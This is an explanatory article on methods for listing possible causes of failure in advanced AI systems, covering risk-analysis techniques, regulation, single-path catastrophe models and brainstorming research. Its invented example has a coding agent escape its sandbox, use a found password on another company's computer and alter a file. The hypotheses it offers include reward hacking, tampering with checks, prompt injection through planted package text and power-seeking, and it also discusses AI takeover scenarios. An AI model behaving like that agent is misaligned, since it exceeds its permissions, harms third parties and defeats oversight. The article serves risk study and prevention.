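# Structured Methods for Generating Failure Hypotheses in Advanced AI Risk Analysis

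## What a failure hypothesis is and why analysts collect several

Failure analysis for advanced AI looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers in the nuclear, aerospace and chemical industries have long done the same kind of analysis. They call its first stage risk identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong before estimating how likely it is. In AI, the systems of interest are general-purpose and include large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose and software, and the agents that companies build by connecting such models to tools. The methods range from whiteboard meetings to automated attacks on a running system, and each gives analysts a list of possible causes of failure to check.

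### The terms, on one example

An invented case, the agent example, makes the vocabulary easier to remember. A company tests an AI coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it must repair a program until the program passes its automated checks. A network filter is meant to limit the agent's connections to one server that supplies software packages. A monitoring program logs the agent's commands and alerts an engineer when something looks wrong. During one run, the agent connects without permission to another company's computer, logs in with a password from the project files and changes a file there.

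A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. The working password in the project files is one, and a gap in the network filter is another, though neither causes harm on its own. Usage varies a little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards body ISO, which defines hazards as sources of potential harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to a model's latent capabilities, so the hazard would be the agent's skill at getting into other computers. The definition used here covers both.

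A failure mode is a way in which a system can go wrong, described by what it does or fails to do. "The agent changes files outside the sandbox" is a failure mode, and so is "the monitor raises no alert". Neither phrase mentions a cause. A failure hypothesis supplies one: it is a claim that a named cause could produce a named failure mode through a stated mechanism. For the changed file, analysts might write down these:

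- Someone left an old rule in the network filter, so a connection to an outside address went through.
- The project's documentation named the outside computer as the place to install the finished program, and the agent's instructions never excluded it.
- Training had rewarded the model for passing checks by any route, and changing that file made the checks pass.
- An attacker had planted text in a software package, and the agent treated the text as an instruction.
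- Training had left the model with a general tendency to gain access to more machines, whatever the task.

More than one of these hypotheses can be true. The one about the old filter rule is compatible with any of the other four, and some of them may depend on it. But they call for different repairs. Correcting the filter would stop this particular login, but it would not change a model that passes checks by any means, and next time that model might tamper with the checks inside the sandbox.

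A risk pathway is the chain of events from a hazard to a harm. Here the password is in the project files, the agent reads it, the filter lets the connection through, the agent logs in and changes the file, the other company's service stops, and its customers lose their orders. Two hypotheses can have pathways that differ in only one event.

The last two terms describe a whole list. Coverage is the share of the important failure modes that the list contains. If the test setup had ten such failure modes and the analysts wrote down four of them, coverage would be 40%. Nobody knows the total beforehand, so comparing two lists is much easier than scoring either one. Diversity is how much the items differ in mechanism, not only in wording. "The filter had an old rule", "the filter had a wrong rule" and "someone forgot to update the filter" are three entries, but they describe little more than one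 mechanism.

### What happens to a cause that nobody lists

If analysts miss a possible cause of failure, no one tests for it, builds a safeguard against it or estimates its probability. For example, if they never consider that someone might plant hostile text in a package, evaluators won't put such text in one to see how the agent responds, and engineers won't screen packages for it. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of the listed causes in effect gives the missing one a probability of zero. This is why participants in the workshop of Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods may yield only lower bounds on risk.

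A short list of hypotheses also does damage after an incident. An engineer who investigates the changed file will probably find the old filter rule within the hour. The rule is a real fault, and it explains how the connection got out but not why the agent tried to make it. If the engineer has no other hypothesis to check, the investigation may well stop there.

Some safeguards work without a list of possible causes. Cutting the sandbox off from every network would have prevented the outside login whatever the cause, which is a good reason to look for safeguards late in the pathway, where many causes lead to the same step. But this agent needed packages to do its job, so the company kept one connection open. A company that makes such an exception has to think about what could come through it.

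### The closed list in classical risk assessment

In the classical view, a list of failure hypotheses should be complete, or nearly so. According to Jackson and colleagues, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts broke the catastrophe down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities using logic. Such a calculation omits any event missing from its list, so it relies on the assumption that failure modes are, as Jackson and colleagues put it, "broadly identifiable and specifiable in advance".

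That is a fair assumption for a pump, which has one job, a maker who drew the plans, and a service record from many others like it. A general-purpose AI model has no single job. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers also lack a blueprint of the model's logic from which to predict its behaviour, because they fit its internal values to data. Jackson and colleagues add that such models can fail in ways that mask the error in their output, that their capabilities can change quickly, and that the result depends heavily on the people and setting around them. Developers also often assess a model early in its life, while many of the harms appear only after other firms have built it into products.

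Classical methods, however, fit some parts of the agent example better than others. They work for the network filter because a person wrote its rules, and a competent engineer can go through them and list the ways they could be wrong. The model contains no such written rule for when the agent may use a password it finds in a file, so classical methods fit it badly, but it would be a mistake to give them up for the filter as well.

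Past incidents only partly fill the gap. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may hold the events that drew public attention instead of the most probable or most severe ones. Records of past incidents also cannot include unprecedented failures. Catalogues of risks have grown long, but their length is a poor guide to how many distinct risks they cover. Jackson and colleagues report that the MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the largest, includes many overlapping entries, which is the same problem as the three filter entries on a much larger scale.

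One proposed repair is to start from a list of aspects of the AI system instead of ready-made scenarios. In a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors go through aspects such as the system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do), and ask what hazards each could create. This helps, but assessors still largely depend on a closed list, which now needs to include every aspect that matters.

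### What developers do and what the rules require

Companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of these frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or speeding up AI research, and on propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. They cover affordances and deployment context less systematically. In the agent example, a company following such a framework would measure the agent's hacking skill carefully but examine the password and the filter much less carefully.

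Touzet and colleagues call the published scenarios helpful but not yet comprehensive, because they tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

The European Union's most detailed requirements are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may comply by other means and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

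The safety chapter, available in an unofficial online copy as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic" risks, roughly those specific to the most capable models. Under Measure 2.1, signatories list risks that could stem from the model, drawing on sources such as incidents and near misses, and work out which of them are systemic. They then add a fixed set of risks that the Code specifies. Under Measure 2.2, they commit to developing scenarios for each identified risk. Under Measure 3.3, they commit to risk modelling, which the glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.

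The later steps in the Code, from analysis to the decision whether a risk is acceptable, apply only to identified risks, so they depend heavily on the first list. Measure 3.1 widens the search by offering expert interviews and panels, incident reviews and forecasts as ways to gather information, and Measure 3.2 does so by requiring some open-ended testing of the model to find unexpected behaviour. The Code covers models rather than whole systems, although a recital extends the assessment to the surrounding software as far as a provider can reasonably foresee it. The assessment would cover the password and the filter only through that recital, if at all.

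The Code does not specify how many hypotheses are enough. It requires signatories to develop an "appropriate" number of scenarios, at an "appropriate" level of detail, using "state of the art" modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what counts as state of the art. A signatory could develop a few scenarios that all depend on the same mechanism and still argue that it had complied.

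California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, takes a different approach. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties in the assessment, and how it manages risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The section prescribes no method for identifying failures and does not mention scenarios.

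The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The agent example is similar in kind to such an attack but far smaller in scale. The word "foreseeable" matters because section 22757.12 does not specify how a developer should foresee these risks.

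### Five ways to produce a hypothesis

The methods differ most usefully in where the ideas come from.

| Source of ideas | What the analysts start from | Methods | A hypothesis for the agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall in groups | The participants' knowledge and imagination | Brainstorming; expert panels; premortems, in which a group assumes that a plan has failed and explains why | The documentation named the outside computer as an installation target, so the agent went there |
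| Combination of uncertain factors | Conditions that could turn out one way or another | Scenario planning; wargames | A more capable model runs on a night with no engineer on duty, so nobody stops it after the first alert |
| Backward reasoning from an outcome | The changed file | Fault trees; fishbone diagrams | A valid password and a gap in the filter were present together, which made the login possible |
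| Inspection part by part | A description of the system | Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA); hazard and operability study (HAZOP); system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The monitor sent its alert too late, so the engineer could not halt the run |
| Experiment on the system | The running agent | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail); automated search | Text planted in a package redirects the agent to the outside computer |

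Only an experiment produces a hypothesis that comes with an observation; the other four methods produce conjectures that someone still has to test. But an experimenter can observe only an existing system in a particular setup, while a group discussion can also cover models that don't exist yet.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) give an early survey of such techniques for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They started with IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, and selected ten techniques. Three of these identify risks: scenario analysis, which works forward; the fishbone method, which works backward from a risk by repeatedly asking "why?"; and typologies and taxonomies, which sort risks into categories. They left out techniques that originated in hardware reliability, as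 well as red teaming and model evaluations, which they considered part of information security or specific to AI. They still urge companies to use evaluations. Their selection therefore omits the last of the five rows in the table and covers the fourth only through STPA.

Touzet and colleagues, surveying the field two years later, brought back several of the omitted techniques, adapting fault trees, event trees and FMEA to AI alongside STPA. Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees and event trees were probably too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political interactions as well as broken components. Touzet and colleagues want scenarios whose steps can later be quantified, and a tree with explicit logic suits that purpose. Their view seems more convincing for the agent example, where most of the parts are software that somebody configured, while Koessler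 and Schuett's seems more convincing for a race between companies that cut corners on safety.

Taxonomies do not fit neatly into any row, since analysts can use them as prompts for almost any method. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them but, as Ziosi and colleagues report, also caution that a taxonomy without supporting data may seem more complete than it is. They advise companies to use several techniques in any given situation.

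## Single-path models of AI catastrophe

Much of the best-known writing on AI catastrophe follows one path from the technology to the disaster, rather than combining techniques as Koessler and Schuett advise. Some authors break the path into conditions that must all hold and give each a probability, while others write one detailed story with dates. Both groups produce very few failure hypotheses, but they make more specific claims about each than someone who only lists causes.

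### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. On this route, people build capable AI systems with faulty objectives, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any objective, and humans permanently lose control. Carlsmith splits the route into six premises about the world by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

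| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would gain them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
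| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 65% for premise 4 is the chance of a trillion dollars of damage if the first three premises are true. The chance that all four are true is 13.5%.

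Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects fully aligned systems to be very difficult to build, but he is much less sure that it would be hard to build systems that behave well only in the circumstances they actually meet. He also thinks ordinary testing would expose many bad systems before release. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. A disaster of that size might also push governments to act.

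He asks readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. Using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note doesn't give new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would be enough to bring the total above 10%, and so would raising each of the first five premises by 6 to 12 percentage points.

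### Multiplying and adding

Carlsmith's calculation uses the product rule, which for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule is exact whether or not the events influence each other. In the agent example, let A be a gap in the network filter, B an attempt by the agent to reach an outside computer, and C a password that works on that computer. With invented values of 20%, 10% and 50%, the chance of the login is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. The 50% must be the chance of a working password for a company that has already left a gap in its filter. Such a company is probably careless about passwords too, so the figure for an average company would be too low.

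A model of this kind is conjunctive: the catastrophe needs every listed condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, and the calculation uses the rule for a union:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction removes the cases counted twice. With more than two causes, it is easier to calculate the chance that none of them occurs and subtract it from 1. Three independent causes at 10% each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If no two of them can happen together, the total is 30%, and if they always happen together, it is 10%. A longer list therefore raises the total only to the extent that the new causes can occur without the old ones, and the three filter entries from the agent example would hardly raise it.

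*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Carlsmith's argument as a conjunctive model and one by Nate Soares as a disjunctive model. It treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B both hold or if C holds alone. Fault trees express this mixture with AND and OR gates.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Splitting an event into enough stages can make it look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple stage fallacy about ten years ago, before he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the idea to argue against a review that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote of the book.

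The blogger estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity. He gets this figure by multiplying his estimates for five steps: a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that more sophisticated methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then defeat humanity.

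People use the fallacy's name for two different mistakes. One is treating an optional stage as required. The agent in the running example might have got in through a software flaw, without a working password. If the flaw lets it in 20% of the time when the password fails, the chance of a login rises from 1% to 1.2%.

Harms lists several routes that the five stages omit, and including them can change the estimate substantially. People could misuse an AI that obeys them, one rogue system could do the damage while most others are aligned, or humans could lose influence gradually as AI outcompetes them. Bentham's Bulldog puts misuse at 8%, about three times the 2.6% he gets for the whole chain. Readers who saw only the 2.6% would not know that he considers another route much more likely.

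Carlsmith accepts the point for his own argument and calls his result a lower bound because, for example, a developer could release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. But he counts only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, so his total excludes misuse, however likely it is.

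The other mistake is to set the conditional probabilities too low, partly because people do not update far enough on the earlier stages. Premise 5 assumes that companies have already deployed dangerous systems and that warnings failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Institutions in that world are evidently bad at containing AI, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. Carlsmith accounts for this and says that things would be "looking dire" by then, but he still gives the premise only 40%. At 70%, his total would be 9%.

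People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. Suppose each of six stages has a true conditional probability of 95%. The product is then 74%, but a cautious estimator who writes 80% for each stage gets 26%, even though the reasoning for each stage may look sound.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did condition on the earlier stages. He contrasts his case with a staged argument about Donald Trump's candidacy, in which a candidate who had survived the first three stages would very probably survive the rest. He thinks AI is different because, even after misalignment and no warning shots, he sees nothing close to a guarantee that everyone dies. Harms remains unconvinced, partly because Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to taking "the outside view on each step", which means falling back on general uncertainty while imagining a very specific world. Harms seems right on this point, because a forecaster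 with no particular view about a stage will tend to give it a moderate probability, and the product of five moderate probabilities is small.

The product rule is a theorem, so none of this counts against it. If the stages are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right. Carlsmith adds that a possible bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some events do require many conditions. An argument with fewer premises can hide conditions that the event requires. People also make the opposite error of finding a detailed story more convincing than the probabilities of its parts justify.

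As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, so in his case the number of stages made little difference. This is a weak test, though, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and admits that he was already used to thinking in six steps.

Some forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, without dividing the path to it into stages. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A direct estimate avoids having to combine probabilities for each stage, but a critic who puts the chance at 5% cannot tell from the number which part of the argument they disagree about.

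A critic who thinks Carlsmith's stages are optional can write out the other routes to catastrophe, give each a probability, and combine the probabilities with the rule for a union. This is more useful than naming the fallacy because others could then check whether the routes are really separate.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares, posting as So8res in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), goes some way towards meeting that demand. He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, above 90% within the lifetimes of people alive now. In his view it is survival that needs a long chain of conditions, and he sorts these into three groups:

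- The state of the world: there must be some way to use an early AGI that prevents later ones from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out.
- The technical work: researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of this without an AGI to study.
- The organisations: staff must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep the technology from leaking.

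Failure in any group is roughly enough for ruin, though Soares says very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation.

Here, the temptation to choose moderate probabilities biases the estimate towards catastrophe instead. If survival depends on ten independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 11%, so an author can make catastrophe look nearly certain by listing more requirements. In a similar example from Harms, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

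Soares anticipates the objection and says that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their individual probabilities, and however many requirements he lists, it cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He then argues that competence is low, citing the US government's handling of COVID, including its ban on private testing.

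This is a good answer, but it makes the list much less important, because the high probability of ruin now rests mainly on one judgement about competence. Soares more or less says so when he names that judgement as the one that could defeat his argument. The list also omits the condition that a misaligned AGI would be able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith includes a similar condition as his premise 5 and gives it 40%, so a good part of the gap between 5% and 90% may come from a step that Soares leaves unstated. The list also shares a weakness with other disjunctive claims, which critics say are impossible to refute.

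### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) takes the same approach more systematically. It starts from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

The first premise fails if scientific limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the dangerous research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful systems exist but do no such harm, either because their goals are compatible with human survival (alignment) or because people can catch and disable every system whose goals are not (oversight).

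Destruction requires all four to fail, so the taxonomy is a chain as well:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

If each of the four stories has a 90% chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 6%. To put the risk at 1% while trusting all four equally, someone has to give each a 68% chance of success, which is a strong claim to make about a worldwide ban or a permanent limit on the technology. In a published reply, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics counts this as a strength of the approach, because it shifts the burden of proof onto people who are confident of survival. Analysts can also use the four stories to generate failure hypotheses by asking what would make each one fail.

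One of Vredenburgh's two main objections is that the model leaves out an existential threat. It counts extinction, partial extinction and serious loss of autonomy, but not a world in which people survive with lives hardly worth living because AI systems have taken most of the resources. She thinks this outcome would be easy to add.

Her other, more fundamental objection relies on the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military and gradually weakens them, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

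Vredenburgh argues that the four survival stories fit only decisive risks. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, humanity would be safe under the model, yet companies and governments could keep installing existing systems everywhere and society could keep getting more fragile. Cappelen and his co-authors also think that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks but doubts it for some accumulative ones, because a weakening system may show no failures until it is close to collapse. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so their shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules. She recommends stress tests for social systems, like those that central banks now run on banks.

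Her objection seems right about the model's structure, but how much it changes the total depends on how likely an accumulative collapse is, and she gives no figure for that likelihood.

### AI 2027, a story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that runs from 2025 to superhuman AI and draws on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and wargames. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

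AI 2027 makes many specific predictions. By mid-2025, AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software repair tasks. In mid-2026, China's government would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. During 2027, AI would go from automating all programming to superintelligence.

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Even if fifteen independent predictions each had an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all fifteen coming true would be less than 4%. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy but acknowledged that they were describing one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A sensible evaluation of such a story would estimate how far off it is and in which direction.

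Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this in February 2026. For each of the quantitative predictions they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, and overall they put it at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a starting point of 72% | 74.5% |
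| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Personal-assistant agents appeared in 2025 but had trouble attracting users, while coding agents spread quickly.

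In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. They also reported that the scenario was clearly wrong in predicting that China would consolidate its AI projects, which had not happened as far as they could tell.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on how they did it. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and the median prediction was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. In August they dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power as out of date, which also removed the benchmark shortfall. Some of the improvement since February may therefore come from the change in what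 they counted. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet, so sceptics can recalculate the results.

The grading also lets them revise their dates. One of their milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than do without it. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of faster progress on coding tasks.

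A list of causes allows none of this. The five hypotheses about the changed file in the agent example have no dates, so none of them can be late, and nobody can use them to work out that events are moving at three quarters of the expected speed. An author who writes a dated story also has to make its parts fit together. If the leading company trains a far larger model next spring, the author must also give it the money and chips by then.

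However, the grades are much better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about catastrophe. The two endings start from roughly the same premises, so a correct forecast of 2025 revenue supports both equally. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the related complaint that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned.

Planning around a single date is also risky in practice. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility and rejects any plan that needs more time than that, but he also rejects plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

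### Clear disagreements and missing routes

A chain of premises makes it easy to find a crux, the claim that accounts for a disagreement. If one person gives Carlsmith's premise 3 a probability of 5% and another gives it 80%, they know to argue about how hard alignment is and can leave economic incentives aside. A chain also makes it possible to link evidence to specific premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which parts of his argument a finding about misaligned or power-seeking systems affects.

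A single-path model leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people or misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He is also generally suspicious of his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". Kasirzadeh's slow collapse is missing too, since it can happen without any AI system trying to take control.

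In the agent example, one chain might be that training gives the model a general tendency to gain access to more machines, the filter has a gap, and the monitor raises its alert too late. Each link is clear enough to test. But suppose the agent logged in only because the project's documentation named the outside computer as the place to install the program. Then the first link is false, but the other company's file has still changed.

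## Brainstorming, premortems and expert panels

A chain that begins with a power-seeking model will not lead anyone to consider the project documentation. Someone has to think of it separately, and the easiest way to make that more likely is to meet with several people who know the system and ask them what could go wrong. How much the meeting produces depends on seemingly minor procedural details, above all whether people write down their ideas before discussing them.

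### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, made brainstorming popular in the 1950s. He gave groups four rules:

- Produce as many ideas as possible.
- The wilder the ideas, the better.
- Combine and improve ideas that others have suggested.
- Do not criticise.

In the agent example, a facilitator would write "How could the agent reach a computer it has no permission to touch?" on a whiteboard. People would call out answers for a quarter of an hour while someone wrote them down, and save criticism for afterward. Osborn claimed that under these rules the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

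Experiments soon contradicted him. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with "nominal groups", which were groups in name only because their four members worked separately. The researchers merged the lists from each nominal group and removed duplicates. The nominal groups still produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such comparisons. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

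Diehl and Stroebe then tested three explanations. People might leave the work to others because nobody can tell who contributed what (free riding). They might hold back ideas for fear of what others will think (evaluation apprehension). Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

In a test of free riding, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen, Germany, brainstormed for 15 minutes about relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected to be assessed on their own ideas, and the rest on the pooled ideas of four people. Talking groups averaged 32 ideas when members expected individual assessment and 24 when they did not. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 84 and 65. Free riding therefore reduced the number of ideas somewhat, but working in a talking group reduced it much more.

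Evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged, greatly reduced the number of ideas people produced when working alone. Students who believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, or that a class would later watch them on video, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, against 47 for students who expected neither. But this did not explain why groups do worse. If members of a talking group already fear one another's opinion, an outside judge should affect them less than it affects people working alone. An experiment with 64 students found no reliable difference of this kind, though Diehl and Stroebe admit that the sample may have been too small to show one.

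In an experiment on production blocking, students sat in separate rooms and suggested ways to reduce unemployment. A panel of lights showed them when someone else was talking, and some had to wait until the lights went out before they spoke.

| Condition | Had to wait for a turn | Could hear the others | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking group in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
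| Separate rooms, with headphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, no headphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, without lights | No | No | 106 |

Waiting to speak cut the number of ideas roughly in half, and it made little difference whether people could hear each other. The groups were not short of time, since talk filled only 73% of the session. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later investigated whether the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

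Each row of the table covers only three groups, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the difference is much more reliable because 18 earlier results agree with it. Earlier work also found that the gap widened as groups grew from five to nine people, which is about the size of many project meetings.

It is less clear whether the extra ideas are any good. Diehl and Stroebe rated quality only in the experiment with the schoolboys, where they counted an idea as good if it got the top score for originality or feasibility and nearly as high a score on the other scale. Nominal groups had 13 good ideas and talking groups had 3 with individual assessment, compared with about 6 and 2 with pooled assessment. Average quality was no different, so people working alone also had more bad ideas. A later summary, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, describes the evidence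 that groups produce fewer ideas, and fewer good ones, as overwhelming. However, originality is a poor standard for failure hypotheses, because an unoriginal one such as the old filter rule may well be true.

The students in Tübingen also had little to lose. Evaluation apprehension could matter much more in a company, where the engineer who wrote the filter rules may be sitting opposite the manager who decides promotions.

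### Procedures that start with writing

Diehl and Stroebe suggest the simplest remedy, which is for people to list their ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. The nominal group technique is a meeting format with this structure. Everyone writes silently, members take turns reading out one item at a time until the lists are empty, the group discusses what each item means, and members vote privately on which to pursue. People still have to wait their turn to speak, but they don't forget their ideas while waiting because they have already written them down.

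In brainwriting, people pass around sheets of written ideas and add to them. This keeps Osborn's third rule, building on other people's ideas, without making anyone wait to speak. Diehl and Stroebe cite what they call tentative support from an experiment in which groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote them down than when members dictated them to a recorder.

The Delphi method removes the meeting altogether. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect expert judgements. For the agent example it would run like this:

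1. A facilitator recruits a dozen people, such as security engineers, model trainers and operators of similar systems. They answer separately, and nobody sees who gave which answer.
2. Each member lists ways in which the agent could cause harm outside the sandbox.
3. The facilitator merges the lists and sends the result back. Members rate how likely and how serious each item is, and give reasons.
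4. The facilitator circulates a summary of the ratings and reasons. Members may revise their answers, and those far from the rest explain why.
5. The rounds stop when the ratings have settled or the budget has run out.

Anonymity reduces evaluation apprehension and gives a junior engineer's item the same weight as a director's. But almost all the new hypotheses come from step 2. The later rounds tend to bring opinions closer together, which may be useful for an estimate but is risky for a list of hypotheses. If one member out of twelve thinks that text in a software package could redirect the agent, the item should stay on the list however low the other eleven rate it, because that member may be the only one who has seen it happen.

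The choice of panel members probably matters more than the number of rounds. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that few people have both deep knowledge of a risk domain and a good understanding of AI, and thought that useful estimates require both. Listing possible failures is less demanding, since one member can contribute knowledge of networks and another knowledge of training.

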